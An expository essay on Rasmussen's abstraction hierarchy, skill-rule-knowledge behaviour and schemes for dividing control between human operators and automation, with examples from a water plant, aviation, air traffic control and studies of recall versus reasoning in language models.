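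Suppose the operator decides to protect the first reservoir. On the way down, the operator chooses the target state, such as full flow to the first reservoir and half to the second. The operator then defines the task, which is the change in operating conditions that will produce this state, plans which valves to move and in what order, and moves them.

Trained operators seldom go through all this. Rasmussen found two kinds of shortcut. In the first, an activity leads straight to a later state of knowledge, as when an operator looks at the panel and sees "pump failure" instead of a dozen separate readings. In the second, one state of knowledge leads directly to another, as when an operator who recognises a pump failure already knows the task. Rasmussen and Goodstein compare these shortcuts to the if-then rules that engineers put into expert systems. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template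 and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) shows where the three kinds of behaviour appear on the ladder. Knowledge-based behaviour follows the whole route, rule-based behaviour cuts across the middle, and skill-based behaviour runs directly from the alert to the action along the bottom.

People starting up a power-station boiler typically recognise the state of the plant, name the next task and carry out a practised sequence. Rasmussen noticed that highly trained operators hardly read their instruments. They guessed what the plant was doing and looked at the panel only to check the guess. This is very efficient, but an operator may miss a reading that has nothing to do with the guess.

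All the shortcuts across the middle skip the top of the ladder. Once trained operators have identified the state of the plant, they generally know what to do, and Rasmussen thought that only a very unusual situation would make them weigh goals. He added that doing so can be crucial in a critical situation. He also worried that operators get most of their practice on events that do little harm, because dangerous events are rare in a well-designed plant. This practice then interferes with how they handle a dangerous event, because a few familiar features can set off a well-trained response. The operator fails to do what was necessary and may also do something harmful.

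Even so, skipping the top is often sensible. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues conducted more than 150 interviews about critical decisions with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and other experienced people. As Naikar recounts, very few had compared a list of options. They usually recognised the type of situation, thought of a typical response and, if they had doubts, imagined carrying it out. Their first idea was usually good. But these people had long experience of events they could see for themselves, whereas a power-station crew may meet a serious accident once in a career, through instruments.

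Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted displays to warn experienced operators about the risk of a hasty response and then help them reason. In their version of the ladder, the decision maker can be a person or a computer. Naikar likewise describes the ladder as a tool for analysing what has to be done, regardless of who does it. The ladder includes a step where someone or something has to weigh the goals, but it gives no reason to assign that step to a person.

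### Crossing the two schemes

The abstraction hierarchy describes the system, while the skill-rule-knowledge scale describes how an agent controls its own actions when dealing with that system. People easily confuse them, partly because both have a top and a bottom, and partly because Rasmussen himself called the decision ladder a "ladder of abstraction". An operator in the water plant can deal with the same level of the hierarchy by skill, by rule or by reasoning. Someone who confuses the two scales may wrongly assume that operators handle equipment by skill, functions by rule and purposes by reasoning.

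| Level of the plant | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keeping the temperature pointer on its 40 °C mark with practised touches of the heater control | Applying "safety before production" by habit and shutting the reservoir down | Working out which users should go short after a pump failure |
| Abstract function | Moving a valve control to keep two bars on a screen, for inflow and outflow, at the same height | Comparing inflow with outflow whenever the temperature drops, because the manual calls for it | Working out where a missing 100 kW could have gone |
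| Physical form | Finding a valve handle by touch in the dark | Replacing any pipe with a rust stain | Reasoning from chemistry about why a pipe is corroding at one joint |

The skill-based entry in the top row is the least natural, since the plant responds slowly and gives the operator little to track by hand. The entries on the corroding pipe and on "safety before production" count most strongly against the assumed match.

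Suppose a technician finds that a steel pipe is corroding only where it meets a brass valve. No rule in the manual covers this. The technician reasons that two different metals touching in water form a weak electric cell that slowly dissolves the steel. The matching joint on the other stream should therefore be corroding too, and an insulating piece between the metals should stop it. All of this is knowledge-based behaviour, yet it concerns the pipe's material and location, which belong to the bottom level of the hierarchy.

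"Safety before production" is about what the plant is for, so it belongs at the top of the abstraction hierarchy. But an operator can apply it without thinking about purposes, by shutting down a reservoir whenever a certain alarm sounds. Whoever wrote the rule presumably weighed safety against production once, and the operator reuses the result. That is usually what the company wants. But if the reservoir supplies a hospital, cutting off the water may be more dangerous than leaving it on, and an operator acting by habit won't notice.

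Rasmussen and Goodstein give a more elaborate rule of this kind. They advise the supervisor in a major disturbance to first consider the consequences for production and safety, then look for other ways to perform the lost functions, and only then search for the physical cause. A crew could memorize this order and so start at the top of the hierarchy out of routine.

The scales also differ in how experience affects them. With experience, operators come to follow a rule for a task they once had to reason about, and perhaps eventually do it by skill, while the pump or the energy balance stays at its level in the abstraction hierarchy. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the kind of control people use depends jointly on the demands of the task, their experience and the form of the display, so a task is not knowledge-based in itself. This makes it difficult to use the skills, rules and knowledge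 scale to allocate work between people and machines, as the engineer Mary Cummings later did, because the same task may need reasoning from one operator and only a rule from another.

Leaving people the upper levels of the hierarchy is therefore a different proposal from leaving them the reasoning. A designer who followed the first could end up with supervisors who apply purposes by rote. If people were left the reasoning instead, they might spend their days reasoning about corroded pipes while a machine ranked the customers by a stored formula.

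### Recall and reasoning in language models

Rasmussen devised the three categories for people, and they fit language models unevenly. Skill-based behaviour fits worst, because he defined it by bodily movement and continuous signals, and a model that reads and writes text has neither. An automatic controller that tracks a temperature fits that category better.

AI developers use the word "skill" for what Rasmussen would call a rule. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a lasting unit of guidance stored outside the model's weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. One example, from the AI company Anthropic, is a package of written instructions and small helper programs that its model Claude can open when it needs to handle PDF files.

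Agents can misuse such rules much as people do. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined failures that skills had caused. The largest group, 86 cases or 68.8 percent, were faults in carrying out the task. Many arose when an agent found a skill on the right topic and treated its examples or default settings as requirements. In one spreadsheet task, the agent entered a bare ratio where the task called for a percentage. A comparison run got the scaling right, which suggests that the skill caused the error, not the agent's arithmetic. These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often skills help. But the mistake resembles the one at Three Mile Island, because in both cases familiar features prompted the use of a procedure that didn't fit.

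When a model has no stored instructions to open, it is harder to tell whether it is using a learned pattern or reasoning. The same difficulty exists with people. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays whose cues matched the plant's physical constraints one to one, and they pointed out that an operator who just followed such cues would appear to be reasoning. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) raises the same problem for office work. Rasmussen recorded technicians while they worked, but someone who has only the finished spreadsheet may not be able to tell whether an error came from a rule or from reasoning.

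A correct answer from a language model is similarly ambiguous. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from memorisation, in which a model produces a near-verbatim copy of text it has seen and tends to fail if the wording changes much. For instance, a model can name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof by recalling a textbook definition. Rasmussen's category of rules is broader than memorisation. An operator who always compares inflow with outflow is following a rule, but can apply it to numbers nobody has written down before. A model may likewise have memorised a method without having memorised any particular answer.

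Researchers can rule out remembered answers fairly easily. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used the language model GPT-5 to rewrite school mathematics problems with new numbers, names and settings but the same solution steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) adds a check that a reasoning model's answer changes when a small edit changes the meaning and stays the same when the problem is paraphrased. A model that passes both tests isn't repeating remembered answers, but it may still be following a learned procedure for problems of that type, particularly if the solution steps stay the same.

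*MemoReason* (2026) replaces real people and things in a problem with fictitious ones to test how much models depend on familiar names. Earlier studies it reviews linked models' success at arithmetic to how often the terms appeared in the training data, and found that logical accuracy dropped when the numbers were outside the usual range. That looks like reliance on familiar patterns, since someone who understands the mass balance of a 4-tonne reservoir should have no more trouble with one of 80 tonnes.

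The results can also depend on the test. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examined benchmarks in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a widely used benchmark, surface features of the second sentence often indicate the answer, so a model can score well without comparing the two sentences. On new items without such cues, every language model in the study scored between 93 and 98 percent. The models could evidently draw the inference without cues, but MNLI couldn't show whether they were using cues or inference when both would work. An experienced operator can also use either method, so asking whether a model as a whole "really" reasons may be the wrong question.

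Some researchers look for the difference inside the model. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) proposes that if recall and reasoning use separate mechanisms, disrupting one should leave the other intact. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity can separate questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for facts. However, this separates types of question rather than ways of answering them, and a model might recognise a reasoning problem and still solve it by following a learned procedure. *Reason to Rote* (2025) gives a reason to doubt any clean division, because the parts of a model that produced memorised wrong answers seemed to include the parts that it used to generalise correctly.

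Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't settle the matter. Rasmussen had comparable records from operators who thought aloud. When asked in the discussion of his 1976 paper what part of the mental process such records could reveal, he answered, "So far I don't know." *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports that models sometimes gave the right answer to a mathematics problem even when the written reasoning was removed altogether. They had either worked out the answer internally or remembered it, so it did not depend on the text.

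Rasmussen and Lind thought that the mechanisms behind well-adapted performance would show only when the adaptation broke down. The most informative tests are therefore cases in which a familiar rule and sound reasoning lead to different answers. In the leaking reservoir, more water enters than reaches the users, and the outlet temperature falls. A model that has learned to compare inflow with outflow will correctly suspect a leak. If the description also includes a newly fitted cleaning line that draws off exactly the missing amount of heated water, the readings are the same but there is no leak, so a model that still reports one is following the rule.

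A model that gets this right might be applying a more refined rule, and the tester would need another variation to find out. Such tests cannot exclude every possible rule, but they can show how well the model performs as the plant departs from familiar conditions. The plant's owner needs to know this before relying on the model in an unforeseen emergency.

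## Schemes for dividing the levels between people and machines

An owner who knows how well a machine performs still has to decide what to hand over to it. Designers have kept decisions for people for three reasons: people make them better (competence), people are entitled to make them (authority), or the arrangement saves time or attention (convenience). These reasons can conflict. For example, the manager of the water plant may have the right to rank the customers when only the operator is free to do it.

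### Allocation as the last stage of design

Rasmussen and Lind divide work between operators and computers as the last step in designing a control system. The designer first describes the plant as flows of mass and energy, traces how faults would spread through it and works out which measurements would reveal them. Next, the designer determines what control actions the plant needs and what decisions lead to them, without considering who will make those decisions. The designer then lists the different ways of making each decision. Finally, the designer compares what each way demands with what designers, operators and computers can supply. Following this order makes the designer less likely to automate whatever is easy and leave the rest to the operator.

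For much of the plant, the result is an ordinary design in which standard controllers hold temperatures and levels steady, and either an operator or an automatic device works through a prepared start-up sequence. Diagnosis is harder to allocate because there are several ways to do it. A symptomatic search matches the readings to the patterns of known faults. This can be very quick, but it depends on somebody having met or imagined the fault. A topographic search compares the plant with its normal state, part by part. It can locate a disturbance that matches no known fault, but it takes a lot of memory and careful inference.

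Expert troubleshooters start with familiar symptoms, notice when the symptoms are unreliable and then switch to the topographic search, where a computer can help them. Rasmussen and Lind thought a computer should work in the opposite order, first searching the flows systematically until the measurements yield no more information, then prompting the operator for further symptoms or the location of recent repairs. In the water plant, a computer could establish that the first reservoir's energy balance is 100 kW short and that no water is leaking, but it might not find the cause. An operator who remembers that a technician replaced the outlet thermometer yesterday could then identify it in a few minutes.

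During a complex emergency, whether the operator or the computer is better suited to make the next decision may change several times. Rasmussen and Lind therefore doubted that a designer could allocate these decisions once and for all. They suggested that the operator and the computer work on the same problem in parallel, one deciding while the other monitors and guides, and that they swap roles as the situation changes. In 1982 they were still planning experiments on this kind of cooperation. They gave no rule for who decides when to swap, which would matter if the operator and the computer reached different but well-supported diagnoses.

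This proposal does not reserve any level of the hierarchy for people. Rasmussen and Lind kept the hierarchy of goals separate from the hierarchy of decision-making, and they considered the distinction essential for allocating work. A goal's position near the top of the plant's hierarchy does not imply that a person should handle it. They also warned that operators may think about a task at a different level from the one the designer intended. An operator whose task is to restore a mass balance may think mostly about valves, and the extra work of translating between the two could make the task a poor fit for the person. The displays influence which level operators prefer, so the designer has to plan the displays and the allocation of work together.

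### Sub-goals and sub-tasks

Rasmussen and Goodstein left part of the control to operators and distinguished two common ways of sharing it with the designer. The two parties can divide sub-goals, so that each pursues its own aim, as when the designer's automatic shut-down protects the plant while the operators keep up production. They can also divide sub-tasks, taking different steps towards the same aim. In a typical emergency procedure, the operators diagnose the fault, then look up the priorities and plan of action that the designer has stored for that type of event.

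In the second arrangement, the designer has already set the priorities, and the control room operator diagnoses the problem. "Leaving the goals to people" could mean leaving them to the designer or to the operator. In practice, neither arrangement divides the work cleanly, because operators also have to check the automatic protection and adapt the stored plans.

Rasmussen and Goodstein preferred that the designer give the computer models of the plant rather than ready-made conclusions. The computer would check that the readings agree with one another and with the known properties of the equipment, calculate the mass and energy balances, and compare the results with normal states recorded during routine operation. It could then show, at each level of the hierarchy, how the actual state differs from the target. In the water plant, the display might show an outlet three degrees too cold, an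 energy balance 100 kW short and a heater drawing its normal power. The computer would not recommend an action. The operators would choose priorities among the goals "depending on their perception of policies and available resources".

The computer would help again with planning. It could show which combinations of working equipment would serve a chosen function, and it could carry out a routine sequence once the operator had picked a target. Operators would have less data to piece together but would have the new job of finding the right display.

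One reason for this division was that designers cannot foresee everything. After Three Mile Island, engineers tried to write procedures that would guide operators through a diagnosis by rule. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought this risked "trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare events", after which operators would stop trusting the advice. After the designer has finished, regulators also issue new requirements, markets shift and pumps go out for maintenance, and the operators are there to learn of these changes. Rasmussen and Goodstein also thought operators could take on the authority and responsibility for the decisions.

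They expected the expert systems of the time to be more reliable at ranking choices in a plan than at diagnosis. They objected mainly to judgements made in advance about hypothetical events, so their objection is weaker against a machine that weighs the goals during the event with current information. Such a machine would still need information about the new regulation and the missing pump, and somebody would still have to authorise it to act on its ranking.

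### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a much-cited scheme of ten levels of automation, graded by the machine's share in a decision. It appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the version engineers now usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it.

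At level 7 and above, the computer acts without waiting for a person. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) describes the scale as one of authority, meaning who has the final say. The level does not depend on what is being decided. At level 6, the water plant's controller might give the operator thirty seconds to veto a small valve adjustment, or the same thirty seconds to veto cutting off a hospital. Anyone who wants to leave purposes to people therefore has to specify separately which decisions each level applies to, for example by allowing level 10 for the valves and no more than level 4 for ranking customers.

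The scale also combines authority with communication. The computer has the same power to act at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in how much it tells the person. *A framework for describing interaction* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) remarks that the machine communicates less as it becomes more autonomous, until only a silent black box remains. Engineers can separate authority from communication. A controller could move every valve on its own and still explain each movement to the operator, who might then be able to tell when to take over.

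The ten levels do not include a reason for choosing one over another. For an undersea vehicle, the reason may be signal delay between the vehicle and the surface. If a mechanical arm has to correct its grip faster than a picture can reach the operator and a command can return, the arm has to make the correction itself. This reason concerns competence, and it applies to fast movements near the bottom of the hierarchy, but not to the decision about whether the vehicle should be recovering the object at all.

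### Cummings's allocation by uncertainty

Cummings offered engineers more guidance on what to automate than they had from an existing list. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up that list in 1951, before the development of a US air traffic control system. They credited machines with speed and consistency, and people with judgement and the ability to cope with variation. Cummings instead started from Rasmussen's skills, rules and knowledge, added expertise as a fourth category, and ordered the four by increasing uncertainty. By uncertainty she meant that nobody can determine the situation precisely, often because information is missing or poor.

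Skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, provided the machine's sensors are reliable. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based tasks, the machine can organise and filter data. Where a task calls for expertise, people reason better than machines but can use them as teammates.

Uncertainty can matter more than whether a task depends on skill or rules in deciding if a machine should do it. A surgeon's hand movements are highly skilled, yet Cummings noted that surgical robots remained under the surgeon's direct control because their sensors could not reliably provide the feedback needed for automatic control. Finding the quickest route by road is largely a matter of rules, but an accident or bad weather missing from the software's data can make its route useless.

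She illustrated the division with the Airbus that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing its engines. The captain had to decide whether to try for a nearby airport or ditch, and he chose the river after a quick mental simulation. Meanwhile, the flight control system trimmed the aircraft and kept it at the right gliding speed, which pilots find difficult.

Another accident in the same year shows a weakness in the scheme. Ice caused the sensors on Air France Flight 447 to give false information, and the pilots, who lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope, crashed. Cummings's criteria would have assigned this situation to people because uncertainty was high. But it is little help that people are generally better than machines at such tasks if the crew has never practised them. Cummings herself defined an expert as someone who has dealt with many different conditions, and observed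 that thousands of flying hours without a failure do not make a pilot an expert.

Cummings also departed from Rasmussen's scale by putting expertise above knowledge. Rasmussen expected experience to turn reasoning into rules and eventually into skill. Cummings described expertise as fast judgement that doesn't compare every option, which resembles the shortcuts that Rasmussen's trained operators took. If the two are alike, the most "human" category may involve a good deal of pattern recognition, and a machine that learned enough patterns could take it on.

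Some of her premises concern people and still hold. People struggle to sustain attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and their muscles respond with a lag of about half a second. Other premises concern the machines of 2014. Nobody could program intuition, and optimisation programs were brittle because they could take account only of variables that designers had identified and quantified. Computer vision lagged far behind human sight. To show how immature learning from unlabelled images was, she cited an algorithm that was only 15.8 percent accurate, yet 70 percent better than the previous best. She thought that Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, searched large databases for formulaic answers rather than showing knowledge.

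From these premises, Cummings concluded that true expertise was outside the realm of computers "for now". Later AI systems can undermine this part of the allocation even if people's abilities don't change. A separate experiment at the time supported her case for cooperation. It had one operator and several searching robots, and letting the operator coach the automated system improved results by up to 50 percent over leaving it alone. But the experiment tested only one pairing of operator and system, and a better search program might gain less from the coaching, or nothing.

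### From the joystick to the mission

Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams*, object that levels of automation centre on the technology and give little insight into how the whole system operates. They propose the Level of Human Control Abstraction, which instead grades a system by how detailed its operator's control must be. It has five levels, each requiring less detailed control than the one before.

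A small fixed-wing drone can illustrate all five levels. Under direct control, the operator uses joysticks to set the motor's power and the positions of the rudder and other control surfaces. Under augmented control, the operator uses the joysticks to set how the drone should turn, tilt and accelerate, while software positions the control surfaces and corrects for crosswinds. Under parametric control, the operator gives an autopilot an altitude, a speed and a heading. Under goal-oriented control, the operator picks a goal, such as landing at a certain place, and the software plans the route and avoids obstacles. Under mission-capable control, the operator describes the whole mission before take-off and might not touch the controls again.

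These steps move from equipment towards goals, much as Rasmussen's levels do, but a destination isn't yet a functional purpose. A drone might fly to the same field to deliver blood or to photograph a protest, and even at the fifth step the software does not choose between them. The person who specifies the mission still makes that choice, but has to make it before take-off, when nobody knows what the drone will meet on the way.

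Johnson and colleagues suggest that operators need to pay less attention as their control becomes less detailed, and that a system should let them move between the steps. Their argument is mainly about convenience. Attention also determines how the scale classifies mixed cases. A driver using cruise control has handed over the speed but still steers, which takes up the driver's attention, so the car counts as being under direct control. In other cases, the machine's competence determines the step. One commercial drone, built for operators with minimal training, offers only mission-capable control because it flies too close to obstacles for people to react in time.

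Less detailed control doesn't necessarily reduce the operator's responsibility. The F-16 fighter has a system that warns the pilot of an impending crash into the ground and, if the pilot doesn't respond, perhaps after losing consciousness in a tight turn, levels the wings and flies to a safe altitude. The system cannot detect other aircraft, and Johnson and colleagues accept that the pilot remains responsible for avoiding them, conscious or not. Assigning this job to the pilot makes sense as a record of what the system doesn't do, but an unconscious pilot cannot do it.

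### A level above purpose

Lundberg and Johansson designed the Joint Control Framework to follow such changes of control moment by moment. They drew up six levels after comparing Rasmussen's hierarchy with two other models, one of how people keep a process within bounds through continuous action and one of how they understand a situation. The table lists the six levels with their closest counterparts in Rasmussen's hierarchy. Its examples are abridged from Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg's *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a design for air traffic control.

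| Level | Closest level in Rasmussen's hierarchy | Example from air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | None | Safe and efficient traffic in a certain airspace at a certain time |
| Effects | Functional purpose | Keeping aircraft a certain distance apart; minimising delay |
| Values | Abstract function | Trade-offs between these goals |
| Generic | Generalized function | Making a plan to achieve the chosen goals |
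| Implementations | Physical function | Carrying out the plan within the limits of the situation |
| Physical | Physical form | Positions of aircraft on the radar screen |

A frame is an understanding of what kind of situation this is. If demand on the water plant suddenly doubles, an operator who thinks it is a busy morning will try to keep both reservoirs at their set temperatures. But the temperature hardly matters if the town is on fire and the fire brigade is drawing the water. Lundberg and Johansson put frames above purposes because the frame affects which purposes apply. In their example, a person tells an automatic system that a particular journey is an emergency transport.

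The boundary is not very clear, though. By Rasmussen's definitions, "safe and efficient traffic" is a functional purpose, yet the table lists it as a frame. Frames also differ in kind from the levels below them, because Rasmussen's hierarchy describes the plant, while recognising a fire is something a person or machine does when dealing with the plant. That is closer to a step on the decision ladder. Adding a level for frames makes the step visible but doesn't by itself settle whether people or machines should take it.

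For each episode, the analyst marks when someone perceives something, decides or acts, and at which of the six levels. The marks go on six parallel lines, like notes on a musical score. One of Lundberg and Johansson's two episodes comes from a prototype for managing dense drone traffic over a city. The operator watches congestion on a heat map and sets a limit on it. The software then allows fewer drones to take off, and the operator checks the effect on the map. The operator does all of this at the level of values. The operator can also look at the flights that the software is about to refuse and overrule it drone by drone, which moves the work down to the physical level.

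The notation shows mismatches between what operators have to decide and what they can see or control. Without the heat map, the operator would have to estimate congestion from the positions of individual drones. With the map but no way to set a limit, the operator would have to guess how much each cancelled flight would help. Even with both, an operator who doubts the software needs to trace a congestion figure back to the flights behind it. Lundberg and Johansson conclude that people have to work out the higher-level consequences when automation is simple, and what is happening at the lower levels when it is advanced.

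Another reason for supervisors to examine the lower levels is that handing over the "how" can also hand over part of the "why". For example, a drone carrying medicine may add as much congestion as one carrying a pizza. If the software refuses flights without regard to their cargo, it has in effect set the priority between the two customers, even though the operator formally controls the trade-offs.

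A machine can also control a person. Many aircraft have a system that orders the pilot to "pull up" when the ground is too close. Lundberg and Johansson argue that this system controls the pilot, who has no real alternative to obeying. On the ten-level scale the computer has only made a suggestion, and the pilot still flies the aircraft, but there is no time to weigh the warning and hesitating may be fatal.

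The reversal is in who controls the action, and people still set the purpose. Engineers built the system to keep aircraft from hitting the ground, an aim the pilot presumably shares. In Rasmussen and Goodstein's terms, the designer takes one sub-goal, protection, and here uses the pilot to carry it out. The reversal would be more serious if the pilot had a good reason to fly low that the system could not take into account.

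Lundberg and Johansson offer the framework for describing a division of work, without recommending a particular one. They had not applied it in a completed design cycle, and the drone episode shows how a proposed system should run.

### Consulting people at their own level

When automation reaches its limit and suddenly hands over control, a person has to work out both the situation and what the machine was doing about it. Nylin and colleagues used the framework to design an alternative, the Autonomy Degradation Workspace, in which software and an air traffic controller work side by side. The software resolves conflicts between aircraft, while the controller sets goals, makes longer-term plans and coordinates with other people. When the software can't resolve something by itself, it prompts the controller for input at the level where the controller is already working.

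In their scenario, two aircraft at the same altitude will pass closer than the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would bring it within 2.5 nautical miles of the next controller's sector, which the usual rule forbids. A left turn would follow the rule but lengthen the flight. A human controller might call the neighbouring controller and ask for an exception. The software has neither the authority nor the means to do that, and the human controller may know something about the neighbouring sector that the software doesn't.

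The software presents the question to the controller as a conflict between efficiency and the border rule, and shows that no other traffic is in the way. The controller then only has to decide whether the saving is worth a call, and the software converts the answer back into a route. If the software only asked for permission to turn the aircraft right, the controller would have to study the radar to find out why.

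The software also estimates how busy the controller is and looks for a suitable moment to consult them, neither so early that the conflict may disappear nor so late that the controller has no time to think. If it finds no such moment, or gets no answer, it turns the aircraft left. This lengthens the flight but doesn't reduce safety. Alarms and emergency procedures still handle critical situations, so the design doesn't cover the cases that worried Rasmussen most.

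The controller has a role in this scenario because of authority as well as competence. No person is needed to calculate the turn. The controller cannot waive the border rule alone, but has the authority to ask a colleague for an exception. If an aviation authority gave the software a link to the next sector and permission to negotiate, the only remaining reason to consult the controller would be what he or she happened to know.

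The design also makes the controller depend on the software's account of the problem. If the software has missed a third aircraft, the controller will not learn of it from a clear question about efficiency and borders. Nylin and colleagues expect a well-designed system to free people from having to understand in detail how it works. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted operators to have the whole background of a decision, so that they could judge when the machine was wrong. Nylin and colleagues' approach saves more attention, but Rasmussen and Goodstein's gives more protection against a mistaken summary. The scenario cannot show which is better, because the advanced software was imaginary and the researchers scripted the aircraft's movements in a simulator.

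### The schemes side by side

The table translates each scheme into Rasmussen's levels where it can.

| Scheme | Level that people keep | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen and Lind | None permanently; in complex emergencies, operator and computer swap roles | Competence |
| Rasmussen and Goodstein | Priorities among goals, on the upper levels | Competence, from knowledge of current policies and equipment; also authority |
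| Ten levels of automation (Sheridan and Verplank) | None in particular; people keep anything from the whole of a decision to no part of it | Authority, with no reason given for granting it |
| Cummings | None in particular; people keep tasks that need knowledge or expertise | Competence |
| Level of Human Control Abstraction (Johnson and colleagues) | Functional purpose at every step, and lower levels when control is more direct | Mainly convenience |
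| Joint Control Framework (Lundberg and Johansson) | None fixed; trade-offs on the level of abstract function in the drone episode | None, because the framework only describes the division |
| Autonomy Degradation Workspace (Nylin and colleagues) | Functional purpose and the trade-offs of abstract function | Authority and local knowledge; convenience for the timing and wording of questions |

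## What it means for a machine to reason about purposes

Some designers left the upper levels to people because they assumed that no machine could handle purposes and trade-offs as well. Whether that assumption still holds depends on what the machine has to do, because "reasoning about purposes" covers at least four abilities.

A machine acts in line with the goal of supplying the first reservoir's users with water at 40 °C if it runs the heater so that the water comes out at that temperature. It represents the goal if something in its memory or program stands for it, such as a record that the heater is there to serve these users. It draws inferences about the goal if it can work out that a failed pump puts the supply at risk. It chooses or revises the goal if it settles on 38 °C instead, perhaps because the users would hardly notice and the electricity bill would fall.

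The same four abilities apply at every level of the hierarchy, and a machine can have one of them without the rest.

### Height, speed and energy

Engineers designed the Total Energy Control System (TECS) to control an aircraft's height and speed together. An aircraft of mass m, flying at height h and speed V, has a total energy of

E = mgh + ½mV²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the energy of its height and the second is the energy of its motion. The engines add energy and drag takes it away, so the total changes at the rate (T − D)V, where T is the thrust and D is the drag. The elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down, barely changes the total. It divides the energy between height and speed.

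A 60-tonne aircraft flying at 100 metres per second at a height of 1,000 metres has about 589 megajoules of energy from its height and 300 from its motion. Climbing another 100 metres takes 59 megajoules. If the pilot raises the nose and leaves the thrust equal to the drag, that energy comes from the aircraft's motion, and the aircraft slows to about 90 metres per second by the time it reaches the new height. To keep the aircraft's speed constant, the engines have to supply the energy, for example with about 10 kilonewtons of extra thrust for a minute.

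In a conventional design, an autopilot holds the height with the elevator, and a separate autothrottle holds the speed with the engines. If the aircraft is 50 metres too low and 4.8 metres per second too fast, the autothrottle cuts the thrust while the autopilot raises the nose. The climb then uses up the extra speed, and the engines have to speed up again. The Total Energy Control System (TECS) leaves the thrust alone because the aircraft already has the right total energy, and uses the elevator to turn the extra speed into the missing height.

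Amelink (2010), in *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, mapped TECS onto the abstraction hierarchy and found that the hierarchy could show the reasons for the system's design. Amelink had to search for the right interpretation of the levels, and the energy principles tended to get lost among the other constraints in the diagram. The reasons were in the diagram, not in the aircraft. TECS follows the energy balance because its designers built the equation into its control rules.

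TECS therefore embodies the abstract function of flight, and because it calculates with energy, it also has a rudimentary representation of that level. It has no representation of the functional purpose. It receives the desired height and speed as numbers, and nothing in the system represents the passengers, the runway or the other traffic. If the crew enter the wrong height, TECS will manage the aircraft's energy just as well on the way to it.

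Amelink's opening example, an accident near Amsterdam in February 2009, shows how much this can matter. A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 with a conventional autothrottle was approaching the runway when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a false reading. The autothrottle switched to the mode meant for the last moments before touchdown and cut the thrust while the aircraft was still well above the ground. Cutting the thrust serves the purpose of landing only when the aircraft is about to land. The autothrottle had no representation of that purpose, so it could not check whether the action still served it. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the word "RETARD" on the flight displays was the only cockpit indication or warning that referred to the wrong mode, and the crew could not have been expected to see what it meant for them.

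### A model of flows and goals

A drawing can represent a purpose without acting on it. Morten Lind's multilevel flow models are such drawings, although a computer can store them too. They describe a plant as flows of mass and energy, in more or less detail, together with the goals that the flows serve. Rasmussen and Lind used a small set of symbols for what happens to a flow, including storage, transport, distribution and barriers, with separate versions for mass and energy. Another symbol marks a condition that must hold before a function can work. They drew such a model for a nuclear power plant and included safety among the goals the flows had to achieve.

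In a flow model of the water plant, the pipes into and out of the second reservoir transport water, the vessel stores it, and the wall is a barrier that should let nothing through. The heater supplies energy only if the vessel contains water. The goal is to supply users with water at 20 °C, and the model records which flows that goal depends on, so someone who has only the drawing can tell what the heater is for.

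To diagnose a fault, a program also needs a target state for each function. Designers work out the targets from the top down, starting with what production and safety require. The program can then search topographically, comparing the actual state, part by part, with normal, specified or forbidden ones. Rasmussen and Lind pointed out that this gives unforeseen events a kind of structure, since even an event nobody imagined must show up as a departure from some target.

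Suppose a contractor connects a hose to the second reservoir to wash a lorry, without telling anyone. No designer would have listed this as a fault. The meters show 6 kilograms of water entering every second and 6 leaving for the users, so the amount stored should be constant. But the level is falling as if another half kilogram were leaving every second. Both transport functions match their targets but the storage function doesn't, so the program looks for a flow that should not exist.

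The program can narrow the search with the energy balance. The feedwater arrives at 10 °C and the heater supplies about 251 kW, enough to warm 6 kilograms per second by ten degrees. If the missing water were escaping from the pipe between the inflow meter and the reservoir, only 5.5 kilograms per second would reach the heater, and the temperature would climb towards 20.9 °C over the next half hour or so. The temperature stays at 20 °C, so the missing water reaches the reservoir before it is lost. The program can report that the barrier around the second reservoir is letting water through, even though it has no information about hoses.

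It can also infer the effect on the goal. If the reservoir holds 4,000 kilograms and nobody intervenes, it will be empty in a little over two hours and the supply to users will fail.

These are real inferences about the plant's abstract function and its purpose, but they are limited. The same readings would appear if the outflow meter were reading low or the level gauge were drifting, so the program can offer only a short list of possible causes. It also depends on the engineer's model. If the engineer left out a drain pipe, the program will report a leak in the wall whenever someone opens the drain. And if both reservoirs can't be kept full, the program can calculate how long each will last but can't rank their users unless someone has programmed the ranking.

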